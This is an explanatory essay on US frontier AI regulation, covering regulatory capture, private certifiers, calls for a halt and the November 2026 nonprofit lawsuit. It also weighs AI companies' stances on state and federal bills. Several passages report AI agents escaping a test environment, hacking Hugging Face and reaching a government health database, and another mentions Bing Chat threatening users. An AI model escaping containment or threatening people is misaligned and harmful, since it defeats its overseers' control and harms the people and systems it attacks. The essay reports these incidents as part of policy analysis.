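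The November plan fits the regulatory capture argument better than the state laws do, because it includes compulsory waits and a power to block releases. If it applied only to frontier developers, it would spare the small custom models that Sacks mentions. But a company that had just caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI would face the same tests, evaluators and waits with less money to pay for them. The plan could therefore protect the leaders from their closest competitors even if it spared start-ups.

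Kahn doubts that compliance costs determine the level of competition. San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them, although large chains probably find the rules easier to follow. Restaurants are a favorable example for regulation, however, because opening one doesn't take billions of dollars of computing power. Exempting small developers also carries a risk. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

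### Private certifiers instead of a central regulator

Ball proposes a way to have safety standards without a single powerful agency. A legislature would set up a commission to license several private certifiers, which would need technical and legal expertise and independence from the industry. Each certifier would publish its own safety and security standards. Developers could opt out or choose a certifier, which would audit them once a year.

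In return, a certified developer would get a liability shield, which protects it from certain lawsuits. If a criminal used its model to defraud people, the victims couldn't sue the developer for failing to prevent the fraud. They could still sue if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if a model escaped from the developer's test environment and committed the fraud itself. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would continue to apply.

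Ball defends the shield by comparing AI to the telephone network. People who lose money to a telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, because callers can misuse phones in so many ways that no company could pay for all the harm. He also thinks that lawsuits are slow and unpredictable, and that about half the money awarded goes to lawyers' fees and other costs instead of to victims.

His distrust of a central regulator comes from public choice economics, which studies how officials, politicians and lobbyists respond to their own incentives. He worries that AI companies could capture the regulator, and that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies whose work AI threatens could also put pressure on it. A single agency would give these groups one place to lobby for restrictions, such as a rule that a licensed professional must check an AI's work. He adds that governments are slow to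 adopt new technology and that Congress often underfunds its agencies, including the one that enforces export controls on AI chips.

Competition between certifiers could keep costs down, but it could also lead developers to choose the most lenient one. Ball proposes punishing everyone who uses a negligent certifier. Suppose companies A and B both choose a lax certifier, and B's model causes a disaster. The commission could revoke the certifier's licence, and A would lose its legal protection along with B. This gives A a reason to avoid lax certifiers. But the commission might hesitate to revoke a large certifier's licence, because doing so could expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once.

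Although Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking to capture regulators, Ball's proposal to use certifiers instead of a regulator draws heavily on a paper by Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Ball expects some of the certifiers' staff to come from frontier developers and to have a financial stake in those companies. He suggests making these employees sell their shares, limiting how many staff may come from the industry, or keeping recent industry employees off the certifiers' boards.

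## The case for pressure from outside the companies

Ball worries about certifiers who own AI shares, and some campaigners and researchers extend that worry to everything the companies do in politics. They think a frontier developer can't be trusted to shape the laws that bind it, however sincere its leaders are. In their view, legislators, courts and the public have to set the limits.

People reach this position for different reasons. Safety campaigners fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction. Critics of corporate power worry more about harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, and about how much influence a few large companies are gaining.

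### Policy work as lobbying

Officials treat an oil company's advice on a climate bill as lobbying, but some safety campaigners complain that officials are less skeptical of advice from AI companies. Frontier developers recruit policy staff from safety charities and publish research on how governments should regulate AI. Many people see a job on one of their policy teams as a way to serve the public, whereas in most industries a campaigner who took such a job would seem to have changed sides.

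Campaigners begin by arguing that the investors and technology companies that pay for a developer's computing power could back a less careful rival if the developer gave up too much profit for safety. The usual example is from November 2023, when the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI fired Altman. Microsoft offered to hire him and his staff, and he was back in charge within days.

If investors have that much power, they also limit what a company's policy staff can recommend. Executives can veto a proposal that would hurt the business. Often they won't need to, because employees who value their salary, shares and influence will avoid making it. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The argument doesn't apply to most technical safety research, since companies want their products to work reliably.

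Invented figures can illustrate what it would mean to discount a company's advice. Suppose half of all proposed safety rules would work. If a company endorses 80% of the rules that would work and 20% of those that wouldn't, a rule it endorses has an 80% chance of working. If the company looks only at its own costs and ends up endorsing 60% of both kinds, the chance stays at 50%, so officials should ignore the endorsement. They may still need facts that only the company has, but they should check those facts.

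The campaigners are also wary of turning companies' safety frameworks into law, as California and New York have partly done. Legislators who start from a company's draft may never consider rules that the company left out.

The argument goes too far if it implies that companies never ask for costly rules. Amodei supports compulsory waits and wants companies to remain open to lawsuits, both of which would cost Anthropic money. A more plausible version is that companies accept some expensive rules but not those that threaten the whole business. Amodei's opposition to a general pause fits this version, although he also gives reasons unrelated to profit.

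### The case for a halt

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months. PauseAI, a campaign group, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organization, want governments to agree on an international halt. In November 2026, four nonprofits asked a court to impose limits on five American developers. They explain their reasoning in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

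The plaintiffs begin with failures that have already happened. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI found out days later. The plaintiffs cite reports that developers later investigated dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of similar events. In one, an agent gained access to an Australian government health database.

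The plaintiffs argue that developers don't fully understand their systems and can't reliably control them. As the systems become more capable, the same kind of failure will do more damage. Once AI can improve itself without human help, people may lose the ability to stop it. The plaintiffs therefore want development to stop while the failures are still fairly small.

The incidents are good evidence that developers can lose control of their agents. The plaintiffs are forecasting when they go from a hacked database to a catastrophe, and they support that forecast partly with the companies' own statements. Amodei, for example, said in 2025 that there was about a 25% chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". Such statements show that the executives took the danger seriously, but they are still opinions.

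A pause stops development for a time, regardless of what developers can show. A binding limit lets them continue once they meet a condition, such as proving that they can control a model. If nobody knows how to meet the condition, the limit works like a pause. Under either measure, the developer has to show that a model is safe before building it, instead of officials having to show that it is dangerous.

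Amodei's argument that researchers need capable models to study is a weak objection to a halt at today's level, because researchers would keep today's models, and he thinks they can learn a great deal from them. His other objections, about lost benefits and authoritarian rivals, still apply.

### Safety research as an argument against regulation

Critics of corporate power are suspicious even of the companies' safety work. In August 2024 the US government's AI Safety Institute signed research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, took this to show that companies had persuaded the government to let industry expertise lead regulation. Its *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* contrasts this cooperation with the industry's response to SB 1047, a bill that would have required basic documentation and reviews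 for a narrow class of models. Large parts of the industry fought the bill.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) gives a more detailed version of this argument. It builds on the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 study of file-sharing programs such as Napster. Wu described two ways people can reduce the burden of a law. They can avoid it by designing a technology that it doesn't cover, or they can change it, mainly by lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that AI companies use technology both to avoid laws and to change them.

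End-to-end encryption is an example of avoidance. A messaging company that can't read its users' messages can't hand them to the police, which saves it the cost of handling requests for them. Synthetic data, which a computer generates to imitate real records, may also help a company avoid privacy law, because the company can argue that it never collected the data from anyone.

Safety evaluations can help a company change the law or block changes to it. Developers describe their tests as rigorous enough to support the voluntary promises in their safety frameworks, but they have also called the science of testing too "nascent" for detailed legislation. In a 2024 response to SB 1047, Amodei called this "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Governments and universities then work to improve the tests, which makes the voluntary system look more credible while binding rules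 are delayed.

Yew and Judge compare this arrangement to the credit-rating agencies that took money from the banks whose bonds they rated. They also point out that Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests companies' models, often doesn't publish its results or say whether the companies acted on them.

They make a similar argument about two other practices:

- **Open-source releases.** Google asked European lawmakers to leave open-source software out of the AI Act because it was important to innovation. The final law exempts much of it.
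- **Automated alignment.** Anthropic's "Constitutional AI" uses one AI system to supervise another. Calling such a process automatic can hide the people whose labour it depends on, and can make it harder to say who is responsible when it fails.

Yew and Judge don't claim that these techniques are useless or that the companies are insincere. Encryption can both protect users and save the company money. The two descriptions of safety tests can also both be true, because a test may be able to reveal a danger without being good enough for a law to treat a pass as proof of safety. By June 2026 Amodei wanted the government to require tests. Perhaps the science had improved enough to change his mind, but in the meantime developers had largely decided for themselves what to test.

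### Waiting for evidence

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said California's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz has argued that governments should add new rules only once they understand the extra risk AI poses compared with existing computer systems. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that such standards favour delay because the companies control much of the evidence.

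In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Other risks leave no evidence until it is too late. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986, and that record made engineers less likely to heed warnings.

Casper and colleagues compare today's demands for proof of AI risks with those that delayed action on tobacco and fossil fuels. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Fred Singer, who opposed action on climate change, wrote in 1990 that the science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action". The paper prints both passages beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047, with the subjects blanked out so readers have to guess which is about AI.

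The resemblance is striking, but it doesn't show that the motives are the same, since people also ask for more evidence when there isn't much. The comparison fits some opponents of regulation better than others. Tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, while Amodei and Musk have said publicly that theirs might be. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who wants more evidence as one group, but they object that one prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had industry ties that the article didn't disclose.

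Their solution depends on distinguishing two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Uncertainty can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner, because the label supplies missing information.

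Casper and colleagues list fifteen policy goals for governments, such as requiring developers to register their most advanced models, report serious incidents and pay for outside risk assessments. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues judged that the European Union had fully met nine of these goals. They judged that the United States had fully met only one, by setting up a government institute to study AI. California and New York have since required developers to report incidents, among other duties.

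Written records would also affect lawsuits. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down possible dangers, because an engineer's email could help the other side win. If the law required developers to write risk assessments and let courts compare them, a careless company would be easier to identify.

Developers might object that so much paperwork is a burden, but the largest have already promised to do some of the most demanding work, such as risk assessments. They might also fear that the information will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that it would do so only if policymakers found it persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

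This is a strong argument for reports and audits. It gives much less support to a halt, which is substantive regulation.

### Disagreements between the two groups

Safety campaigners and critics of corporate power have often treated each other as opponents. The computer scientists Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Deborah Raji, for example, have accused the safety community of distracting lawmakers from present harms such as biased algorithms, according to Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*. Safety campaigners usually answer that extinction would be permanent, so governments have to act before there are any victims.

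The groups also disagree about whether talk of extinction helps the companies. A warning that a product could end the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may attract investors. Such a warning can also make the company's experts seem indispensable. Yew and Judge add that when officials focus on how opaque and uncontrollable AI is, technical fixes can look like a complete solution, and nobody examines the business incentives.

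But the same warnings can also cost the companies money. The nonprofits' complaint quotes the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX and a paper from Google DeepMind, along with Anthropic's warning to investors about insurance. Companies can also use present harms as a distraction. Transformer quotes Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, who wanted people to concentrate on "current problems" instead of "speculative future risks". Since a company can use either subject to avoid the other, the rules it supports reveal more about it than the dangers it chooses to discuss.

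Both groups want compulsory evaluations, binding standards and more democratic control over AI, and both supported the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI. The incidents of 2026 have brought their concerns closer together. When an AI agent breaks into a health database, it causes the kind of present harm that critics of corporate power care about and shows the loss of control that safety campaigners predicted.

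### The November 2026 lawsuit

This overlap shows in the four nonprofits that sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November 2026. Public Citizen is a long-established consumer group, Heat Initiative campaigns for children's safety online, and the Alliance for Secure AI warns about the dangers of advanced systems. The fourth plaintiff is the Irreplaceable Education Fund.

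The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful. Two involve trying to build AI that improves itself and AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. The other three involve releasing systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control.

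The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to public health or to the public's enjoyment of life and property. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law generally have to show that they lost their own money or property. This probably explains the claim, reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026), that the nonprofits had to divert resources from planned work to deal with threats from AI.

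California nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best at the time of filing. A second order would bar AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into more capable ones, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). Existing products could stay on sale. The judge would have to decide what "more capable" means, though, since a new model might be better than the old one at programming but worse at biology.

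As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response. The plaintiffs have a difficult case because they want a judge to stop much of an industry, largely to prevent future harm. A judge could conclude that the legislature should make that decision.

Public officials have brought narrower cases. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes claims against OpenAI alone, under the same law and for public nuisance. It concerns the roughly two-and-a-half-day attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. These claims should be easier to prove than a forecast because they concern a past event.

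Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, seeking financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that the models share human values.

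After Florida's September filing, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. This is weak evidence that the lawsuit worked, because OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) places the pause after a research model had gained limited internet access, and the pause ended on 1 October.

### Do outsiders know enough?

One objection to outside pressure is that legislators and judges don't understand AI well enough to regulate it. Clark and Hadfield wrote in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) that governments work much more slowly than AI advances and have little money to catch up. Clark worked for OpenAI at the time, but people outside the industry have made the same point.

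A badly designed rule can even reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes a mathematical model in which one company builds a general-purpose system and another adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. When the regulator sets a weak safety standard for the second company alone, overall safety can fall, possibly because the first company does less safety work and expects the second to make up the difference. In the model, suitable standards for both companies improve safety and performance. This result supports regulating frontier developers directly, rather than setting weak rules only for the companies that adapt their systems.

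Casper and colleagues' process rules partly address officials' lack of knowledge. Officials can require a developer to report accidents before they know how to make its model safe, and the reports help them learn. Governments can also hire their own specialists. Yew and Judge agree that officials need technical expertise to judge what companies tell them. A court enforcing a halt would need much more expertise, since it would have to compare the abilities of secret models.

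### Would the work move elsewhere?

Another objection is that pressure on one company or country will move the work elsewhere. Clark and Hadfield note that AI is a global technology, while most regulation applies only within one country. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a forum post, describes a scenario in which a frightened United States bans AI in every doubtful case, and argues that heavy regulation can leave the regulating country with less power.

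Factories facing strict climate rules may move to places where they can pollute freely, a problem economists call "leakage". AI rules could have a similar problem. Suppose a rule prevents 100 units of dangerous AI work in the United States, but 40 of them move abroad (these figures are invented). If the work is equally dangerous there, the rule has removed 60 units of danger. If foreign developers are careless enough to make each unit twice as dangerous, the rule has removed only 20. If each unit is two and a half times as dangerous, the total danger stays the same, and above that the rule increases it.

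Nobody has reliable figures for AI, but the example shows that a rule can still be useful when some work moves abroad. Abiri (2025) goes further in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, arguing that a country doesn't become safer by removing its own safeguards to win the race, because if every country does so, they all share the danger. This is a good reason for countries to regulate together, but it doesn't settle what a single country should do if the others refuse.

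Moving work between companies is easier to prevent. In response to Florida's lawsuit, an OpenAI spokesperson asked for policies that cover "the entire AI industry – not just one company". The nonprofits' suit comes closer to this because it names five developers, so none of them could take customers from the others by carrying on. It would still leave out Moonshot and every other developer that isn't a defendant. For that reason, PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want an international agreement, but a California judge can't order one.

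## Whether companies' positions on bills follow their interests

State legislatures have written most of the American rules that bind frontier AI developers, and companies took sides on many of the bills. A company's position on a bill can help outsiders judge how far to trust the company, but only when concern for safety and commercial interest would have led it to different positions.

Suppose a company that cares mainly about safety would endorse a certain bill 90% of the time. If the bill is cheap, a company that cares mainly about profit might endorse it just as often, so an endorsement reveals nothing about motives. If the bill is expensive, the profit-seeking company might endorse it only 20% of the time. The safety-minded company is then 4.5 times as likely to endorse it. An observer who began by thinking both kinds of company equally likely should now be about 82% confident that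 this one is safety-minded. (These figures are invented.)

Critics can call almost any position selfish after a company takes it, so testing whether positions follow interests requires a prediction made in advance. The simplest prediction is that a profit-seeking company will support a bill if it would cost the company less than the likely alternative. Such a company would oppose a mild law if the alternative were no law, but support it if the alternative were a stricter one. Concern for safety doesn't always predict support for a bill, because someone who fears AI may still think the bill is badly drafted.

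### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. If a violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat of it, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum penalty would have been $100 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation under New York's RAISE Act.

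OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's SB 1047. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should set such rules. A year earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the US Senate that a federal agency should license the most powerful models, a stricter rule than anything in SB 1047. OpenAI may have sincerely believed that only the federal government should regulate AI. It may also have found a strict rule that Congress was unlikely to pass easier to support than a milder one that was about to become law. Its opposition is consistent with both explanations, though commercial interest gave more reason to expect it.

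Anthropic's position on SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, was mixed. In July 2024 it asked for amendments, including limits on the state's power to penalize a developer before any harm had occurred. Lawmakers adopted many of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed it in September. Asking for the amendments suited Anthropic's interests, because they reduced what the bill could cost the company. The letter is harder to explain by self-interest, because a company that wanted only to save money could have kept quiet while its rivals campaigned for a veto.

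### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical incidents. It has no audit or shutdown requirement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September. Its co-founder Jack Clark said the company would prefer a federal standard but that, without one, the bill was a "solid blueprint", according to AI News. The endorsement is weak evidence of concern for safety, because Anthropic already published a framework of the kind the law requires. The law also demands little of Anthropic's rivals. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) notes that Musk's company xAI complies by publishing a bare, general framework. Bullock, a lawyer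 at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks California has no realistic way to make xAI match the detail its competitors provide.

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had written to Newsom in August to argue against regulation that might push start-ups out of California. Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that state AI bills could violate the Commerce Clause of the US Constitution, which limits how far states may restrict trade across their borders. Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September. Most start-ups fall below the law's revenue threshold, so direct cost alone doesn't explain Andreessen Horowitz's opposition. A fear that lawmakers would later extend the rules to smaller companies could explain it, but so could the founders' belief that slowing AI leads to deaths.

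The first version of New York's RAISE Act required third-party audits, which lawmakers removed because of industry opposition, according to a Transformer newsletter report reproduced in Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026). *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reported that the bill still allowed fines of up to $30 million while Governor Kathy Hochul was deciding whether to sign it. The final law allows at most $3 million for repeat violations. The Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, had urged lawmakers to withdraw the bill, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

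Anthropic did not back the bill when the legislature passed it in June 2025. Clark said that the company had no official position and worried that such a broad bill could put smaller companies at risk. When Hochul signed a milder version in December, both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it and asked for a federal law, though they risked nothing by praising it at that stage. In April 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson went further and cited the company's work with lawmakers in California and New York to pass safety requirements and penalties, a description that fits poorly with Lehane's letter.

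### The Illinois liability shield

In the spring of 2026, Illinois lawmakers considered nearly four dozen AI bills, and OpenAI and Anthropic both hired lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital. One of the bills, SB 3444, would have shielded frontier developers from liability when their models caused the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. This protection would have covered cases in which AI helped someone make or use a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Munis (2026) explains in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that a developer would have kept the protection if it had a public safety plan and had not caused the disaster "intentionally or recklessly". The bill included no way to enforce the plan.

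Victims can often win a lawsuit by showing that a company was careless. Under SB 3444, victims of a mass poisoning caused by an AI model would have had to prove that the developer acted on purpose or knowingly ignored the danger. It would not have been enough to show that the developer carelessly skipped a test that a competent engineer would have run. Because this protection applied once 100 people were injured, a careless developer that injured 99 people could have owed $495 million, assuming a hypothetical award of $5 million per victim, while one that injured 100 could have owed nothing.

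Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law typically disregards a company's state of mind when the company does something highly dangerous. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement. Other experts thought the bill was unlikely to pass.

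OpenAI backed the bill. A spokesperson said its approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state governments, said a good transparency law should not give companies a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic supported another bill, SB 3261, which would have required safety plans and incident reports and made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

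After a month of criticism, OpenAI changed its position. In written testimony to the Illinois Senate in mid-May, which Miller quotes, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had testified for the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards. OpenAI had been silent about the shield, she wrote, and "some took it as an endorsement of a no liability framework".

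The explanation could be true, because companies often support a bill without liking every clause. But the shield was the provision most valuable to OpenAI, and the bill's safety requirements were very basic. A company with a lobbyist in the capital would have known that supporting the bill meant supporting the shield unless it said otherwise, which OpenAI did only after the criticism.

That same week OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, which grew out of SB 3261. It requires AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone could die or be seriously injured. They must also hire an independent auditor every year, which California and New York don't require, according to Moore's *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (2026). The governor signed the bill in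 July, and the first audits will take place in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Bullock expects the audits to be weaker than they sound. The law calls for auditors to follow "generally accepted" standards but doesn't authorize a state agency to write detailed rules. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so he expects auditors to compete to cause them the least trouble. If he is right, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted a smaller burden than the word "audit" suggests.

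### Possible motives in Illinois

Concern for its reputation explains the timing of OpenAI's move from SB 3444 to SB 315 better than conviction does, because only the public reaction to the shield changed between April and May. Conviction could still explain the move itself. OpenAI has asked for uniform rules since at least 2025, and its vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, said that similar laws in Illinois, California and New York were creating "a de facto nationwide approach".

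OpenAI may also have wanted to prevent a stricter law. A House bill with rules to protect children from chatbots was still pending, and Anthropic supported it. SB 315 left those rules out. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, had previously sponsored the stricter version and told Moore that she switched because of "recommendations and red lines" that emerged in negotiations. SB 315 cost OpenAI more than having no law, but probably less than the House bill would have.

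Anthropic's opposition to the liability shield may have served its commercial interests, even though the shield would have protected Anthropic too, so it is not strong evidence of concern for safety. A shield is worth more to a careless company than to a careful one. If company A has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster that would cost it $20 billion in damages, the shield saves it $20 million on average, while a company B with a 0.5% chance saves $100 million. A company that believes it is safer than its rivals might therefore prefer that everyone remain liable. Anthropic also gave up little by opposing a bill that experts expected to fail, and its opposition brought it good publicity and made a competitor look worse.

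Anthropic's support for the rules on children is even more consistent with commercial interest. The company earns most of its money from businesses and has required users of its chatbot to be adults, while OpenAI has let teenagers use ChatGPT. Liability for harm to children would therefore have fallen mainly on OpenAI. Anthropic's support may have been sincere, but it doesn't show that the company would act against its interests. Its opposition to the liability shield is better evidence of that, because even a careful company would have given up some legal protection.

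### Federal pre-emption

Pre-emption saves frontier developers the most when no federal rules replace the state ones. In 2025, Congress considered a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. As LawAI points out, no federal AI policy accompanied the moratorium. Its supporters offered to shorten it to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

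Amodei had argued against the moratorium in a newspaper essay in June, calling it too blunt and asking for a national transparency standard instead. This is some of the better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, since the moratorium would have spared it any new state rules for years. A less generous explanation is that Anthropic was already paying for safety frameworks and tests and wanted the law to make its competitors pay for them too.

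In late 2025 David Sacks tried again to secure pre-emption, this time through the annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out. Insurance Journal (2025) called this a letdown for Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz, which had all argued for a federal standard that would override state laws. That position served their interests, though it is also reasonable to believe that one set of rules is better than fifty. Investors were divided too. Reid Hoffman, whose venture firm Greylock owns part of Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys" after Sacks accused it of regulatory capture, as Fortune (2025) reported. Like Andreessen Horowitz, Hoffman had a financial stake in the side he took.

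President Trump turned to an executive order in December 2025, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states with the loss of federal broadband money. According to Just Security, the White House's main targets for pre-emption include state safety laws that make frontier developers report to the government or expose them to liability for catastrophes. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and the California law took effect weeks later.

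### The 2026 federal bills

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. In exchange for federal safety rules, it offered the industry a three-year ban on states enforcing laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Large developers would have had to publish frameworks, report incidents and have a federally licensed independent organization check every six months whether they were managing catastrophic risks adequately. Fines could have reached $1 million a day. That maximum is roughly half a percent of Anthropic's daily revenue, which is about $183 million at its third-quarter pace.

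Bullock called the draft the best federal framework so far but opposed passing it unchanged. It would have let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for frameworks and auditors, which Illinois can't do as well. But he thought courts would probably read the draft's phrase "specifically regulating" to cover more than the three state laws on frontier AI. A coalition letter, Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, was harsher, calling the ban on state regulation "the heart of this proposal" and everything else "wrapping".

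The sponsors responded on 23 July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which bases a developer's duties on its size (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Developers that have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). If a developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, licensed organizations would assess how well it controls catastrophic risk. Whitford's *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department could also suspend a model's release in an emergency.

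In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the bill would override state laws immediately and permanently. Developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks, and ARI thinks the market for independent assessors would take years to develop. In the meantime, there might be no working system at either the state or federal level. ARI also objects to the bill's definition of acceptable risk, which allows a dangerous model if its expected benefits outweigh the danger. The developer, which profits from the release, would make that judgment first.

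The FRONTIER Act is a good test of companies that say they want a strong national standard, because it combines the uniformity they have asked for with audits and a power to stop releases. Safety advocates and researchers praised it in *What They're Saying*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, and Bullock now calls it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Trahan's office quoted no frontier developers among the bill's supporters. TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, welcomed the debate without endorsing the bill. This is only weak evidence that companies are reluctant to back the bill, since they may be waiting for changes or supporting it in private.

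The FRONTIER Act has made little progress. One of its sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to debate and amend it in September and to add rules on containing models after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. But LegiScan's September record, *US HB9925* (2026), lists no action after the bill went to committee in July. Eleven other AI-related measures or versions of them may have moved faster, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the AI bills approved in committee had reached the House floor by 17 September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) blamed the slow progress on a lack of consensus and Trump's opposition to regulation. Congress had still passed no such law by the end of November.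 If it doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

| Measure | Effect on large developers | In favour | Against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Audits, shutdown ability, large penalties | Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Vetoed |
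| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Frameworks and incident reports; low cost | Anthropic | Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI urged restraint | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Similar to SB 53, after lawmakers cut audits and fines | OpenAI and Anthropic, once signed | A software trade group | Takes effect January 2027 |
| SB 3444 (Illinois, 2026) | Liability shield; a large saving | OpenAI, which later disavowed the shield | Anthropic | Overtaken by SB 315 |
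| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Frameworks, incident reports, yearly audits | OpenAI, Anthropic | No leading developer prominently | Signed July 2026 |
| Pre-emption in Congress (2025) | Removes state rules; a saving | OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz sought a federal override | Anthropic opposed the moratorium | Failed twice |
| Executive order (December 2025) | Lawsuits against state rules; a possible saving | Trump administration | Supporters of state laws | State safety laws remain |
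| Great American AI Act draft and FRONTIER Act (2026) | One national standard, with audits | Several safety groups favour the FRONTIER Act | Critics of its pre-emption clause | Not passed |

### Evidence that could separate the motives

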